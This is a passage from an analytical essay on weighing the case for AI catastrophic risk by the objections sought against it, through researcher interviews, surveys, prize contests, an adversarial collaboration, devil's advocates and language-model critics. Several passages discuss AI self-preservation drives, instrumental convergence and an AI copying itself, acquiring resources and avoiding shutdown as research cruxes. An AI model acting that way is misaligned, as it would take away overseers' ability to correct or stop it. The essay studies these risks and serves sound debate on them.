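Karnofsky began to doubt the objection before the result was known, when nobody used it against *Superintelligence*. That was good evidence that the objection did not explain the experts' silence, but much weaker evidence that it was wrong, since he also believed that AI researchers had barely thought about the subject. His better reason was that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools.

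He was right about this. Companies now build AI agents and sell them widely, and the volunteers who checked more than two thousand conference papers in the summer of 2026 used coding agents. As recently as September 2025, Collier wrote that AI systems struggled to form goals and carry out long-term plans, but that every major laboratory was trying to change this.

The prediction failed, but other parts of the objection may still be right. People might still be able to build powerful AI as tools, and might be safer if they did. In 2016 Karnofsky still saw some potential in the approach. The existence of agents removes one way the claim could have been false, but it does not show that agents will have catastrophic aims. Suppose a reader in 2012 thought tools and agents equally likely, and gave the claim a 5% chance if AI stayed a tool and a 40% chance if it did not. The spread of agents should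 raise this reader's estimate from 22.5% to 40%. A reader who had always expected agents should not change their estimate.

Events have also favoured the critics in some respects. Collier recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it spent years in between. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes its author becoming less pessimistic over about five years, mainly because of how language models turned out and progress in aligning them, but still doubting that the work would be finished in time. Garfinkel's point about learning what nobody can specify also looks stronger, because language models have picked up a great deal about what people want without anyone writing it down, though that does not guarantee that a more powerful system will act on it.

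Other objections have not yet been tested. In November 2025 Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aircraft safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults. They pointed out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can learn from weak systems, but argue that the method has to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity, and that success with weaker systems cannot fully test that. Until someone builds such a system, people can judge this objection only by argument, and how well they can judge it depends heavily on how hard each side has looked for flaws in its own case.

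## What turned up when objections were deliberately sought

Most of the critics in the dispute over AI volunteered their objections. Some researchers and charities have sought out other critics by paying for interviews, offering prizes, or asking believers and sceptics to work together for weeks. Karnofsky did something similar when he asked people in technical fields about tools and agents, but they were his friends.

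### Asking AI researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from submissions to two large machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so nobody could decline because they thought that subject was silly. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of invitees replied, and thought the sample leaned towards friendly people who had time and wanted to talk about their work or earn some money.

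In interviews, Gates explained why advanced AI might be dangerous and asked for reactions. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will dangerously fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Of the 95 people who responded to it, 55 called it valid at some point, though at least 18 of those also called it invalid at another. Doubters commonly said that developers would solve the problem in their normal work, that testing would catch it, or that humans have conflicting aims too. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

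Gates's results count slightly against Trammell's prediction that most people picked at random would remain unconvinced, since more than half accepted a central step after a single conversation. But people can accept one step without accepting the claim, and some may not like to tell the person paying them that an argument is bad.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts, turned the nine most common into survey statements, and emailed the survey to a new group of 1,090 people who worked on or studied AI. The consent form promised confidentiality and mentioned no payment. Of the 111 people who responded, 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Because the statements came from Gates's interviews, the survey measures how many people agree with those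 objections and is not an independent search for new ones.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival, or knew only the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure that Field's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, so some people evidently held much the same idea without being familiar with the term.

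Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, only 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Or, as in Trammell's model, people who found the first few pages unconvincing may have stopped reading and never learned the terms. Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, one of which did not mention catastrophic risk, and opinions barely changed. But 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

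A much bigger survey asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, on the whole, existential threats were not what worried them. But a researcher who had refuted the case for catastrophe and one who had never considered it could both answer "misinformation", so their answers are weak evidence of what objections they would make.

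### What a newcomer's objection can show

When people who have just heard an argument keep raising the same objection, the explanation probably didn't address it. Newcomers' objections may also be correct, and they have not yet been through the filter Trammell described.

One of Field's respondents objected to a reading that extrapolated recent AI progress. By the same logic, the respondent wrote, computer chips would eventually have transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which ordinary physics is expected to break down. The objection is a good reason not to extend a trend forever, but it does not show that AI progress will stop before AI becomes dangerous, and answering it would not show that progress will continue.

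If newcomers raise only weak objections, it is harder to say what follows. *Deliberation and confidence change* considers a reader who shows a newspaper claim about masks and coronavirus to a friend, a hospital physician, and assigns her a reliability of 0.7. If this means she would object to 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones, her failure to object favours the claim by 7 to 3. At a reliability of 0.55, which may be too high for someone who first heard the argument ten minutes ago, a failure to object would favour the claim by only about 1.2 to 1.

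Adding more newcomers helps if they think independently. Suppose a strong objection exists and each of Gates's 97 interviewees had a 1% chance of stating it. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would state it would be 62%. But they all worked in AI, and many gave similar answers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.21, like those of Hossain and colleagues' ten AI judges, the 97 would be equivalent to fewer than five independent interviewees, and the chance of hearing the objection would be under 5%.

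An interviewer can ask a doubter to say more, which helps when someone has a good objection but states it badly. A survey with fixed statements doesn't allow follow-up questions, and respondents can raise new objections only in its comment boxes.

### Prizes for criticism

A prize gives critics a reason to spend weeks on an objection instead of an hour. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, offered prizes in 2022 for critiques of its estimates of how much good charities do per dollar. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered larger prizes for essays that might change its views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

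| | GiveWell | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 49 | 135 |
| Main prizes | Two of $20,000, eight of $5,000 | Two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 |
| Other valid entries | $500 each | Nothing |
| Judges | Its own senior researchers | Its own employees and contractors |
| Criterion with the most weight | Likelihood of affecting its funding decisions (30%) | Changing a judge's beliefs (67%) |

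One GiveWell researcher went through the 49 contest entries and listed 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell expected one of the two winning entries to change its estimate for a water chlorination programme by roughly 5 to 10%. It did not expect the contest to change which charities it recommended. Some entrants proposed changes close to what GiveWell was already doing, because its spreadsheets were hard to follow. Others noticed a weak point in its analysis of a malaria charity. GiveWell had fixed this internally months earlier but had not yet published the fix.

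The other winning entry, by Noah Haber, concerned a selection effect. If GiveWell funds the programmes with the highest estimates, it will tend to choose some whose estimates are too high, especially among those it is least sure about. A former GiveWell researcher had raised a similar problem before, and GiveWell admitted that it had never fully addressed the problem. The contest helped mainly by getting GiveWell to take up an objection it had already heard.

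One of the winning essays in Open Philanthropy's contest argued that low interest rates show investors do not expect AI to transform or destroy the world within thirty years. In the comments on Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, several readers were surprised that it had won. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal but had not thought of entering it in the contest. He thought the essay showed only that markets were ignoring the possibility. Another reader answered that investors have strong financial reasons to be right, so their view is at least some evidence.

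Schukraft, when asked how much the essays had changed Open Philanthropy's mind, said they should not be read as "collectively moving our views a ton". As with the best of the ten toxicologists' letters, the fact that the essays moved the judges so little is considerable evidence for the judges' views only if the judges could recognise a strong objection. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether they could, because the judges said they did not endorse everything in the winning essays and, as Mowshowitz complained, readers could not tell which points had impressed them.

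In both contests, people who held the disputed views judged the objections, since only they could say what would change their minds. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* required blind grading in the first round, which gave unknown writers a fairer chance. Under the same rules, longer essays might receive fewer points, which put objections that need a long analysis at a disadvantage.

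Suppose the bee group ran a contest, and each strong objection to its paper had a 60% chance of being among the entries. The paper may face no strong objections, one or two, with the same starting figures as in the earlier example, which gave the claim a probability of 51%. If the judges are perfect and the contest turns up no strong objection, that probability should rise to

(0.4 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.16) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.16) = 0.413 / 0.568 ≈ 0.73

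If the judges recognised only half of the strong objections, the detection probability would be 30%, and the same calculation gives only 61%.

Both organisations also rewarded criticism from outside their contests. GiveWell gave the Happier Lives Institute $20,000 for an earlier critique, which GiveWell expected to lower its estimate for deworming programmes by 10 to 30%. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a 2022 forecasting tournament and called it the best recent challenge to its views on AI. People already studying a question for their own reasons seem to have done at least as well as people who wrote for a prize.

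### Eighty hours of argument

In that tournament, AI experts gave a much higher probability of human extinction from AI than superforecasters did (people with unusually good forecasting records). Neither side persuaded the other. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that two months was too little time when they also had a dozen other questions to discuss. The institute therefore brought 22 people together for eight weeks in 2023 to discuss only AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

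| Median answer | Sceptics (11) | Concerned (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

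The sceptics' objections do not fully explain the five-point fall among the concerned. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed the change to the attention AI risk began to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 was released.

The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these had to be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the participants' disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

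Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so these sceptics had not just failed to hear the case. They thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started by observing that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics' distrust of long arguments, like Nanda's doubts about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is hard to record as an objection to any particular step.

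Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who already disagreed strongly, so the result does not show what most people would conclude after 80 hours. Anyone the arguments had quickly convinced could not have joined as a sceptic. The concerned participants came through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Members of each group also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, which suggests that they were not eleven independent judges.

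The eleven sceptics together spent roughly 900 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. If one person has a 40% chance of finding a strong objection in a full year, as in the earlier example, the chance in half a year is only about 20%. Much of the time also went on reading and forecasting. The collaboration did more to ensure that each side heard and understood existing objections.

Some of the disagreement may come from the definition of catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the researchers' 2024 online summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, wrote that he thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. Someone who agreed might look like a sceptic or a believer depending on whether they were asked about extinction or extremely bad outcomes. The study was published in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg, Karger and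 colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Most of its cruxes will not be settled until 2030.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects seem to change more minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people "just open [their minds] a little wider". But all 29 had finished or nearly finished a project, and those who gave up may have been the most stubborn. Most of the projects also included new experiments, which nobody can yet run on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

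One scholar joined because a critic of their paper had proposed a joint project instead of publishing a comment on it. That was probably good for the research, but someone counting published critiques would have missed the objection.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

A group that can't find a real opponent may ask one of its members to play devil's advocate. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had a sincere dissenter or no dissent. According to the abstract quoted in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, sincere dissent produced a greater proportion of original thoughts, led people to consider the opposite position more, and changed more attitudes. The devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

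Participants in that experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) varied this in a second experiment. The advocate sometimes argued for a position the group knew the advocate held, sometimes against it, and sometimes without revealing a view. The researchers also counted and rated the solutions each group produced. Sincere dissenters did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

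These results support Mill's demand for opponents who believe what they say. The experiments measured how other people thought after hearing dissent, so they don't show that devil's advocates find weaker objections. A member of the bee group who spent a month attacking its paper might find a fault that no outsider would, since insiders know where the data are weak. But the rest of the group might treat the attack as an exercise and become more confident in their claim. Paying a toxicologist who already doubts the paper would reduce that risk, though the group would still choose which doubter to pay.

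### Asking a language model

People can get a language model to produce objections to almost anything with very little effort. Costello and colleagues' experiments show that these objections can be good enough to change minds about conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect does not depend on people treating the AI as a neutral authority. But the model only has to find the facts that answer a particular believer's reasons, since the facts against most popular conspiracy theories are already in print, whereas a strong objection to a new research claim may not have been written down anywhere.

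Persuasiveness is also a poor measure of whether an objection is sound. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports that people who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than people who thought they had debated a human. This is only a correlation, and people may have decided that their opponent was an AI because they had agreed with it. Either way, agreement depended on something besides the arguments.

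AI models have had some success at finding faults that others can verify. In 2026, for example, volunteers used coding agents to check conference papers. Such checks are useful mainly where somebody can rerun the work. Researchers have also begun using models to help opponents design tests together, as in Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

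Another approach is to let models argue with one another. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, cite earlier work showing that debate alone does not make models' answers more likely to be correct, and that models grow more confident as a debate goes on. Their own system gives each model a different philosophical outlook and asks it to defend and revise a thesis. The thesis's score is the average strength of its supporting claims multiplied by n / (n + 1), where n is the number of claims. With an average strength of 0.6, going from three claims to nine raises the score from 0.45 to 0.54. An objection has no strength score of its own and affects the thesis's score only through the claims it attacks.

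Giovannelli and Kent found that the values they gave to the model acting as adjudicator determined the overall direction of the debates. The adjudicator therefore acts as a filter, much like the judges of a prize contest. Using several models from different companies may not add much independence, since the errors of the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, no number of models could be equivalent to more than about 1.8 independent ones.

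None of these studies measured how often a model finds a strong objection that people have missed. Researchers could test this with claims that experts once accepted but someone later refuted, using a model trained only on text from before the refutation. The share of refutations it found would estimate its detection probability, at least for claims that people eventually refuted.

Even if a model did well on that test, somebody would still have to sort its objections. Suppose it lists a hundred objections to the bee paper, of which one is strong. A reader who recognises a strong objection 80% of the time, and mistakes a weak one for strong 10% of the time, will pick about eleven for further study. On average, only about one in thirteen of those will be strong, so a group that gives up after checking the first few could easily conclude that the model had found nothing.
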